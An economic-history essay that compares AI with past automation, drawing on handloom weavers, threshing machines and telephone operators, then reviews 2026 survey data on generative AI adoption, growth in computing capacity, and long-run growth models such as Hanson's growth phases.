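Allen estimates that a standard piece of cloth cost 300 pence to make by hand during the boom, and that a power loom could match that cost at 33 passes a minute. Without the boom, the cloth would have cost 245 pence by hand, and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to match it, a speed it reached only around 1820. On these figures, high pay made the power loom profitable nearly two decades earlier.

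In the Irish province of Ulster, linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, although power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Labour was so cheap that switching to power looms was not profitable. After the famine of that decade reduced the workforce, wages rose and manufacturers began to buy power looms.

| Year | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers |
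|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
| 1806 | Hundreds | 0% | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 2,400 | 1% | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 10% | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 100,000 | 55% | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 108,894 | 71% | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 225,000 | 95% | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 249,627 | 97% | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 400,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

*Allen's estimates for cotton weaving in Britain.*

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by Acemoglu and Johnson, reports that a weaver earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. The cost of living rose by about a tenth between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s, and weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Weavers told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a week's earnings had bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds in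 the early 1820s. They were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for this fall in pay, can't be the whole explanation. In 1820, power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth, and the weavers had already lost more than half their real pay. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so people kept joining the trade. The number of weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, which would have pushed pay down even without a machine. The power loom probably did most of its damage after 1820, by removing any chance that pay would recover.

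The economist David Ricardo seems to have drawn the wrong lesson from the first half of this story. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. That had been roughly true in the cotton districts of the 1780s and 1790s, where weaving took in many people who had lost work in spinning. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter that year he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed his mind. The timing fits, because he had entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief, but nobody has found a document in which he says so.

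### Why weavers stayed as their pay fell

By 1820, cotton factory workers earned 124 pence a week, a quarter more than handloom weavers. Yet Britain had nearly as many handloom weavers in 1832 as in 1820.

At first, handloom weavers had almost no other work to move into. Cotton factories employed 90,000 people in 1806 and 126,000 in 1820, of whom only about 11,000 were weaving. Factory owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Landowners had fenced off much of the common land, which made it harder to return to farming. No other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take in 200,000 people.

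This explanation is weaker for the 1820s, when factories expanded quickly. The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised what weavers gave up by working in one. At home, they chose their own hours, worked alongside their families, and could talk or sing, whereas mill workers had to obey a bell and an overseer. Many weavers also associated mills with the pauper children who had first worked in them. Thompson wrote that weavers resisted the factories "until poverty broke down all defences".

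Both explanations are probably right, but for different people. A weaver's daughter could get a mill job and might dislike it, while her father might not be offered one.

Staying in the trade also made the problem worse, because weavers were paid by the piece and could make up for a lower rate by weaving more. They reportedly worked four days a week in the good years, but 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, by the 1830s. The extra cloth lowered prices further. Low pay also kept the handloom competitive for longer, as it did in Ulster. The number of weavers fell slowly because they would accept so little, so a count of jobs alone would have missed most of the harm until the 1830s.

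### Luddites, threshers and the Swing riots

The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816. Most of those in the Midlands were stocking knitters, who objected to employers using knitting frames to make cheap, inferior goods. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their work. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills with power looms in 1812. These looms wove only about 1 per cent of British cotton cloth at the time and had taken very little work, so the crowds were responding to low pay, expensive food and fear of losing work later. Parliament made breaking frames punishable by death that year.

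Threshers had already lost a lot of work when they rebelled. They beat the grain out of harvested stalks by hand with a flail, two sticks joined by a hinge. Threshing was a winter task rather than a separate trade, so there is no headcount to compare with the weavers', but it was the main paid work on many farms between autumn and spring. Andrew Meikle built a successful threshing machine in Scotland in 1786, and English farmers adopted it during the wars with France, when labour was scarce. Farmers kept the machines after 1815, when soldiers came home and labour became plentiful.

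In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. The protests spread across southern and eastern England, and protesters sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". In *Rage against the Machines*, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) tested whether the machines had caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment to identify parishes with threshing machines, and found that riots were roughly twice as likely in those parishes.

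That comparison alone is weak evidence, because farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Heavy soils suit wheat, and early threshing machines worked best on wheat, so farmers on heavy soil were more likely to buy one for reasons unrelated to local politics. Parishes with heavy soil also had more riots. The method assumes that soil affected unrest only through the machines, which is open to doubt because wheat districts also had many labourers who depended on seasonal work. More convincingly, they found that machines increased rioting less where other jobs were available, and more where enclosure of common land had made labourers poorer.

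Some households may have lost two winter incomes within a generation, the wife's from spinning and the husband's from threshing. The courts hanged 19 of the Swing rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but *Captain Swing* (Hobsbawm and Rudé, 1969) argued that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years afterwards. Protest can delay the use of a machine even when the protesters lose, which is one reason the date of an invention is a poor guide to when workers will feel its effects.

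### American telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected each call by hand, plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almost all of them were young, white, American-born women. Operators made up about 1.9 per cent of employed women in 1920, according to an earlier version of the main study of the trade (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020). AT&T, the telephone company, was then the largest US employer.

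The first automatic telephone exchange opened in Indiana in 1892, but AT&T began to recommend the technology only in the late 1910s. Between 1920 and 1940, it converted exchanges serving over half of the American network to dial service. Smaller cities usually changed their whole service at once, and the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

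These conversions let researchers separate the effect of the machine from everything else that was happening to working women. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dated them from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Its main sample has 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940. Before conversion, employment, marriage, fertility and schooling had followed similar trends in converted cities and in others of similar size. AT&T converted mainly because connecting calls by hand in a large network was getting harder, not because of the local job market. A change that appeared only after a city converted therefore probably resulted from the conversion.

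To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next, ten years later. Many women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to identify them. They compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere and with very similar women in other jobs in the same cities.

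Suppose that 50 per cent of operators in converted cities had stopped working ten years later, compared with 44 per cent of operators elsewhere. If women in other jobs were also 2 points more likely to stop working in the converted cities, something besides the conversion was affecting those cities. Only the remaining 4 points of the 6-point gap would count as the effect of automation.

A decade later, operators who lived through a conversion were less likely to have a job than the women they were compared with, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Some found other work in the telephone industry, but many of the older ones stopped working. The census was taken only once a decade, so the study can't show how long anyone was out of work between censuses.

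Young women who reached working age after the conversion did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier groups, because typing, secretarial and restaurant work grew as operator jobs declined. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a large fall in young women's wages, though the wage data are limited. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found other work for women who would once have become operators.

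The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Even in this relatively hopeful case, the new jobs went mostly to people who had never been operators.

### How fast a trade can shrink without dismissals

A trade can shrink through attrition, meaning that people retire or leave by choice and employers do not replace them. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across all ages, one in forty, or 2.5 per cent, retires each year. If a trade shrinks to a fraction *f* of its original size over *T* years at a steady rate, the yearly fall is

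1 − *f*^(1/*T*).

The table applies this to a trade of 100,000 people that shrinks by 80 per cent.

| Time taken | Yearly fall | Jobs lost in the first year | Retirements in the first year | Other departures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 3.9% | 3,900 | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| 20 years | 7.7% | 7,700 | 2,500 | 5,200 |
| 10 years | 14.9% | 14,900 | 2,500 | 12,400 |
| 4 years | 33.1% | 33,100 | 2,500 | 30,600 |

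The trade ends up with the same number of jobs whether it shrinks over forty years or four. Over forty years, the number of jobs lost each year is close to the number of workers who retire, and people who change jobs by choice could make up the difference. Over four years, more than nine-tenths of those who leave in the first year would not have retired, so most of the reduction has to come through dismissals. If AI shrank a trade this much within the decade that Demis Hassabis expects the whole transformation to take, retirement would cover about a sixth of the first year's losses.

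If employers stopped hiring, 2,500 people would still retire each year, and the trade would shrink by 80 per cent in 32 years without any dismissals. The harm would fall on young people, who could no longer enter the trade.

Handloom weaving shrank much faster than retirement alone can explain. The number of weavers fell from 227,000 in 1832 to 43,000 in 1850, or by almost 9 per cent a year. Working lives were shorter then, but even if careers lasted only 25 years, just 4 per cent of weavers would have retired each year. At least half of the decline must therefore have come from people who left the trade early, and more if any young people were still joining.

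Most telephone operators, by contrast, stayed in the job only a short time. If people keep a job for four years on average, about a quarter of them leave each year. The telephone company could therefore have managed a gradual national decline over twenty years almost entirely by hiring fewer people. But when a city switched to automatic dialing overnight, most of its operators lost their work at once. National figures can make a change look gradual even when it was sudden for nearly everyone it affected.

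### Whether people could go the way of horses

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses on farms. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960.

Demand for horses grew before it collapsed, as it did for the weavers. Railways took over long journeys in the nineteenth century, but they also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of working horses in Britain peaked around 1900, about seventy years after the first major railway opened, and then fell as motor vehicles took over the short journeys too.

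In *A Farewell to Alms*, Gregory Clark (2007) explains that there was always some price at which owners would have kept their horses working, but that price eventually fell below the cost of feed. If a horse costs £20 a year to keep and does work worth £25, its owner keeps it. If a tractor reduces the value of that work to £15, the owner sells the horse. Human wages could likewise fall too low to live on, even if people can always find work at some wage, as economists often argue. Handloom weavers came close to this point, and Allen describes their earnings falling to "bare bones subsistence".

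Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, reply that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. People can also learn a new trade. The four trades show how much each of these advantages helps.

Owning assets helps workers only if those assets keep their value when machines arrive. Many weavers owned their looms, but the looms lost value along with the weavers' skills, and the profits went to mill owners. Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge that ownership of capital is very unequal.

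The right to vote may matter more. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, and no women could. Weavers petitioned Parliament without success, and in August 1819 troops violently broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who were calling for political reform. Workers in a modern democracy have a much better chance of getting compensation or a slower transition. But the vote does not guarantee either, since American women had it from 1920 and it did not protect the operators.

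Retraining worked well for young women who had not yet become operators, and less well for those who had. It also depends on people still doing some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. A horse could do only a few kinds of work, so one new engine could replace most of it. People can do far more, so there is good reason to expect a different outcome from any single machine. That reason is weaker if AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as people do. People would then have to rely on political power and ownership for income, because wages might not support them.

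### What these cases cannot show

Historians study weavers and operators because their trades collapsed, so a list of such cases makes collapse look more common than it is. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (James Bessen, 2016) found that only one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the lift operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation. *False Alarmism* (2017), a report by the think tank ITIF on American jobs since 1850, found that the movement of employment between occupations was at a historic low. Both studies predate the current generation of AI, but they are a better guide than the weavers to what usually happens to an occupation.

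Choosing famous cases can also hide losses. The spinners were the largest of the four groups, but economic historians mostly ignored them until recently because women working part time at home left few records. Schneider considers their case atypical, both because few trades have employed so many people and because output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. But he and a colleague have since found other notable examples of machines replacing jobs, some of which led to long-term unemployment. Nobody knows how many more cases there are among workers who left few records.

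In all four cases, most of the economy still needed human labour. Some former spinners became weavers, many weavers' children eventually worked in factories, and women who would have become telephone operators took office jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that automating telephone switching affected a smaller share of jobs than AI might. If AI took over typing, secretarial and telephone work in the same few years, displaced operators would be looking for work in trades that were also cutting staff.

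## Adoption records: how quickly AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies

How quickly a technology spread among users mattered more to American telephone operators than when it was invented. Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer, but most use it lightly. In August 2026, about 61 per cent of working-age adults used it, and it took up about 5 per cent of all working hours.

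### Three ways to measure diffusion

Economists can record when people in a country first used a technology, count the share of people or firms that use it, or measure its *intensity of use*, such as hours of use or electricity per person. These measures can give very different results for the same technology. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, which would place Russia among the leaders if first use were the only measure. But Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

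The share of users often follows an S-shaped path called a logistic curve:

share = *C* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *C* is the share at which growth stops, *r* sets the speed, *t* is the year and *m* is the year in which half the eventual users have the technology. Growth is fastest in year *m* and slows as the supply of new users runs out. In its early years, a curve that will stop at 30 per cent looks much like one that will stop at 90, so rapid early growth is weak evidence about how far a technology will spread.

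Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve once intensity of use is included. One likely reason is that people can keep increasing their use of a technology after they adopt it. A forecast based on the number of chatbot users could therefore be badly wrong about hours of use, even if it correctly predicts how many people become users.

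### How long technologies took to reach each country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the best-known estimates of when countries first used new technologies, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Hobijn used a model of economic growth to infer from later figures when each technology arrived in a country, so they did not need a record of the first tractor or telephone there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains that the curves of use for any one technology have roughly the same shape in different countries, but some lie further to the right or lower down. If one country reaches every level of telephone use twenty years after another, the model treats those twenty years as an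 extra adoption lag. If its curve starts at the same time but runs at half the height, the model treats the difference as lower intensity of use.

A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the sample to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones and sustainable energy sources. The average lag was 41 years, and lags had fallen over time. Developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. But Comin and colleagues found that such gaps in use shrank by about 4 per cent a year for a typical technology, which halves a gap in seventeen years. For technologies developed since 1925, gaps shrank three times as fast as for older ones.

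Some of the fall in adoption lags may come from the way the data are collected. A country that will adopt a 1990s technology forty years late has not adopted it yet, so it can't raise the average. This is less of a problem for technologies that have already reached nearly every country, such as the mobile phone. The samples also include only major technologies that succeeded, so the averages don't measure how likely a technology is to succeed.

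By this measure, AI has almost no lag. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people in much of the world could open it in a browser within days. But the 45-year average is the time a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it then takes to spread there, so AI's quick arrival doesn't mean the whole process will be 45 years shorter.

Countries may differ much more in how intensively they use AI. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. These figures show how unevenly the equipment has spread, but they exaggerate the gap in use because people elsewhere can use American data centres over the internet.

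### How many people and firms use AI

The most direct comparison with earlier technologies comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* presents their results from nine surveys of more than 40,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. (The tracker's separate figure for use at work in August 2026 is slightly lower, at 40.5 per cent.)

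The three economists measure adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which used data from 2024, found that AI had spread at work only about as fast as the PC, although its overall use had grown faster than that of the PC or the internet. AI's lead over the PC at work is therefore recent.

Comparing AI with the PC by number of users favours AI. In the 1980s, someone had to buy an expensive PC before anyone could use it, whereas a chatbot is often free and runs on a phone or computer people already own. A worker who tries a chatbot once also counts as much as one who spends all day at a PC.

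Even surveys that count users disagree. In May 2026, 65 per cent of American adults told Elon University's pollsters that they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025, as Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril*. A month later, TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported that the Pew Research Center had found only 49 per cent of adults use chatbots at all. Weekly users can't outnumber all users, so the two surveys must have sampled different kinds of people or defined AI differently. For example, some respondents may count the AI summaries in search results.

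Adoption figures also depend on whether a survey measures use by individuals or by households. The Census Bureau's household survey from June 2025 gives 57 per cent, but USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) explains that this counts anyone who said that a member of their household had used AI in the past two months. One person's use could therefore make the whole household count as users.

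Figures for businesses are lower. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. These figures count small and large firms equally, so the overall share can be low even if most large employers use AI. An older Census figure of 9 per cent, which DeLong quotes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counted only firms that had used AI in the past two weeks to help produce goods or services, so a firm that used it only to write job advertisements could have answered no.

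Measures of frequent or paid use are lower still. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) gives both occasional and daily use among employees. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos on people who use AI at least six days a week. Illingworth's *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (2026) cites PNC Bank card data on AI subscriptions.

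| Measure (United States) | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who used a language model in the past week | 65% | May 2026 | Rainie and Anderson |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 | Gallup |
| Adults who use chatbots | 49% | June 2026 | TechSpot |
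| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Businesses that use AI | About 25% | December 2026 | Fortune |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | 19% | August 2026 | Edelman |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 | Gallup |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Households that pay for an AI subscription | About 2% | August 2026 | Illingworth |

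People can make AI use look widespread by citing the top row, or limited by citing the bottom one. The figure for working hours is the most useful for judging economic effects, because it comes closest to measuring how much work people do with AI. If AI users work the same hours as everyone else, they spend about 13 per cent of their working time using it, or a little over five hours in a 40-hour week.

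The rate of growth also depends on the measure. Weekly use in the Elon surveys grew by a quarter in a little over a year. The share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 to 19 per cent between March and August 2026, and the share of households paying for AI in PNC's data rose by roughly 155 per cent in a year. The last two measures started from a much lower base, which makes rapid growth easier, but they suggest that people are using AI more often as well as trying it in greater numbers.

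Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Measures of how well AI suits a task explain only part of the difference in use. Two people with nearly the same job and the same software available can differ in whether they use it at all. A list of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to which tasks people give it or how soon jobs will change.

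### The case for expecting decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which doesn't mean it is unimportant. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. Laboratories may produce better models every few months while hospitals and courts take years to change how they work.

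Applications lag behind inventions partly because impressive systems can be unreliable. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step task without error only about 36 per cent of the time, unless it catches its own mistakes. Developers often discover such failures only when people use the system for real work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that caution and regulation will keep adoption slow where mistakes can kill.

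Adoption then depends on how quickly people change their habits and organisations change their structure, as it did when factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is spreading faster than the PC did, and think it may well have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

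DeLong agrees that organisation is the main constraint. He cites a finding that only 1 per cent of firms describe their use of AI as "mature", meaning that it has changed how they work. He adds that a tool can become universal without saving much time. If AI lets everyone write three times as fast, everyone may also receive three times as much to read. A person who used to write for 30 hours a week and read for 10 would then write for 10 and read for 30, saving no time. Someone who spent 20 hours on each would need almost 67 hours in total. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that AI does not help with reading, since people also use it to summarise. DeLong's description of workplace AI as "glorified autocomplete engines" is out of date now that companies use AI agents, but his argument about organisation doesn't depend on it.

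A shortage of trained people can also slow a technology down. Ding and Dafoe note that the United States gained more from computers than its industrial rivals did, and one of the main reasons they give is that its universities adjusted better to demand for new skills. They found a similar delay in armed forces, where electrical inventions took many decades to spread from one branch to another.

### Why AI might spread faster

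Critics of this view point out that AI reaches users through networks and devices they already have, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires, and the first carts needed animals and firm ground. The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These advantages explain why so many people tried AI so soon, but they explain less about how a company would reorganise its work.

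Individual workers do not always wait for their institutions to adopt AI. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that professionals such as doctors and lawyers were using chatbots soon after the chatbots were released. This weakens the claim that caution will hold AI back in high-stakes work. But a doctor who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot has not changed how the hospital runs, so institutions may still adjust more slowly.

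AI could also do part of the work of its own adoption. Unlike a steam engine, which could not redesign a mill, an AI agent can write software that connects it to a company's old databases, and test it. How much time this saves depends on which steps are slow. Suppose an insurer needs five years to rebuild its claims department around AI, two for software and three for trials, regulatory approval and retraining. If agents finish the software in two months, the project still takes more than three years. If AI also halves the other three years, the project takes about twenty months. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for steps that require people to learn, agree or give permission.

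There is some evidence of how quickly use can deepen when these obstacles are small. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These researchers know the technology unusually well and their employer makes it, so this rate is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for an insurer.

The number of AI users so far supports the critics, while the small share of working hours that involve AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor. How fast that share grows over the next few years should be more informative. Starting from 5.3 per cent, it would pass 40 per cent in three years if it doubled every year, but would take about 35 years if it rose by one percentage point a year.

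### Computing capacity and steam power

Another way to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution is to look at how much equipment is available. British steam engines provided 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and 160,000 in 1830, a 32-fold increase in seventy years. That is growth of about 5 per cent a year, with a doubling time of fourteen years. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, the time needed for a 32-fold increase is

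log 32 / log 4.6 ≈ 2.3 years.

| What grew | Rate of growth | Time for a 32-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| British steam horsepower, 1760–1830 | 5% a year | 70 years |
| Raw AI computing power | 2.6-fold a year | 3.6 years |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold a year | 2.3 years |

This capacity grew in one year by about the same factor as British steam power did between 1870 and 1907. Crafts says that steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement in computer chips.

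Chips and horsepower are not equivalent, however, because AI chips have no single natural unit. Horsepower measures the rate at which an engine does physical work, though even this measure changed in the mid-nineteenth century, when engineers began to use an engine's actual power instead of a nominal rating. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Li combines raw speed with memory and how quickly chips exchange data, because running a model depends on all three. As a result, the same stock of chips grew 2.6-fold by one measure and 4.6-fold by another.

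How many requests a chip can handle also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and a long request from an agent as 128,000. Because the agent's request is sixteen times as long, a data centre can support far fewer agents than people chatting.

More capacity does not guarantee more useful work, either. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Together, these agents could work more hours than all US knowledge workers. But their hours are useful only if there are tasks for them and the results are good enough to use. With steam, 32-fold growth before 1830 added almost nothing to British productivity.

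Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, since much of it came from better chips. The raw computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and its growth may have slowed further. Li and Bye identify the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, as the main limit on production, and note that delays in building data centres could keep finished chips out of use. Even if capacity only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold in five years.

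## Long-run growth data and models: whether economic growth could speed up again

The capacity to run AI agents has been growing far faster than any economy ever has. Some economists think growth in the rest of the economy could also speed up, because economic growth has done so before. World output probably took thousands of years to double in early prehistory, but it doubled in the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019. Economists disagree about whether this speed-up is part of a lasting pattern, and whether AI could restart it if it has stopped.

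### How economists estimate output before there were statistics

For most of history, economists estimate world output by multiplying the number of people by a guess at their average income. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) starts with about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and assumes each had a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 prices, for a total of $1.6 billion. The guess at income is less risky than it looks because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so nearly all the early growth in output came from population growth. Bradford DeLong's income estimates for the same periods are lower, partly because he makes a rough allowance for modern goods being better and more varied.

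The population figures are a bigger problem. Scholars work from a few ancient censuses, such as those of Rome and China, and from estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Open Philanthropy quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Roodman uses, as writing that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". Scholars have also copied and adjusted each other's numbers for decades, so the close agreement between them is weak evidence that they are accurate.

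Roodman takes his margins of error from a database built for climate research: 1 per cent either way for the year 2000, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for 1 CE and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. He also found what looks like a plain mistake in one widely used source. It puts the human population between 1 million and 500,000 years ago at half a million, but the density and land area it gives multiply to 9.65 million.

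Income estimates for even the better-documented centuries depend on assumptions. Roodman assumes that income rises and falls with population between the dates for which he has estimates. His series therefore shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off.

In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong uses the same kind of data to track technology instead of output. His index is average income multiplied by the square root of population. If the population quadruples and average income stays the same, the index doubles. He counts this as technological progress because people must have found ways to feed four times as many people from the same land. He isn't firmly committed to using the square root, and he calls the results guesses.

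| Period | Yearly growth in technology | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–3000 BCE | 0.005% | 14,000 years |
| 3000–1000 BCE | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 1000 BCE–150 CE | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 150–800 | 0.007% | 10,000 years |
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | 1,250 years |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | 410 years |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| Since 1870 | At least 2.1% | 33 years |

*DeLong's estimates for the world, with doubling times worked out from them.*

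On these figures, technology grew about twice as fast during the Industrial Revolution as in the centuries before it, and more than six times as fast as that after 1870. (DeLong also gives 0.45 per cent for the years before 1870, but his index levels imply about 0.34.) "As big as the Industrial Revolution" could therefore mean a doubling of today's rate, to about 4 per cent a year, or a jump like the one in 1870, to about 13 per cent.

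### Hanson's separate growth phases

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks history consists of a few long phases, each with its own steady growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fits two models to estimates of world output over two million years. The simple model adds the phases together. The blended model, which he prefers, lets an old economy and a new one support each other, so one phase can gradually give way to the next.

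| Phase | Doubling time, simple model | Doubling time, blended model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| An unexplained phase from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The two models fit the data about equally well but describe the present differently. The simple model needs an extra phase that doesn't correspond to anything in particular. The blended model avoids this phase but implies that industry began to outweigh the older economy only in 2020, and that growth is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

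Hanson then asks what would happen if another phase began. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he says that farming economies doubled about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and that industrial economies double about 60 times as fast as farming ones. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If the next phase were 60 times faster, the doubling time would be

15 years / 60 = 0.25 years, or three months.

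An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Dividing by 250 instead gives a doubling time of about three weeks.

Hanson's own estimates of the next doubling time vary a lot. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected between one month and four years. The revised paper gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the blended model, but anything from 0.05 to 4 years in the simple one. In the abstract of a later version, he writes that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time measured in days. His article for IEEE Spectrum gives a week to a month, which doesn't follow from the 15-year industrial doubling time he uses there, though it roughly fits one of six years. The factor of 60 also depends on the industrial doubling time. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the factor at 150 if the true doubling time is six years.

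The pattern's bigger weakness is that it rests on two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Two ratios are too few to tell whether there is a rule or what range a third would fall in. One of them also depends on the growth rate of the foraging era, which Hanson estimates mostly from the population at its start and end. Growing from 10,000 people to 4 million takes between eight and nine doublings, which he spreads evenly over two million years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, published on Overcoming Bias, he concedes that the data for the early eras are "pretty poor".

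His dates for the next transition are even less certain, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the method, and some have already passed. When he tested the models on data up to 1900, the simple one predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the blended one predicted 22-fold. But this test covers only growth within a phase, which is easier to predict than the start of a new one.

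Hanson writes that each transition took less time than the previous economy had needed to double. If that happened again, the next transition would take less than fifteen years, which is close to the decade that Demis Hassabis expects. Hanson also lists fire among the famous innovations that were far less potent than whatever caused the transitions to farming and industry, and in his scheme it did not start a new growth phase. Someone who accepted the scheme and compared AI with fire would therefore be predicting no lasting change in the growth rate.

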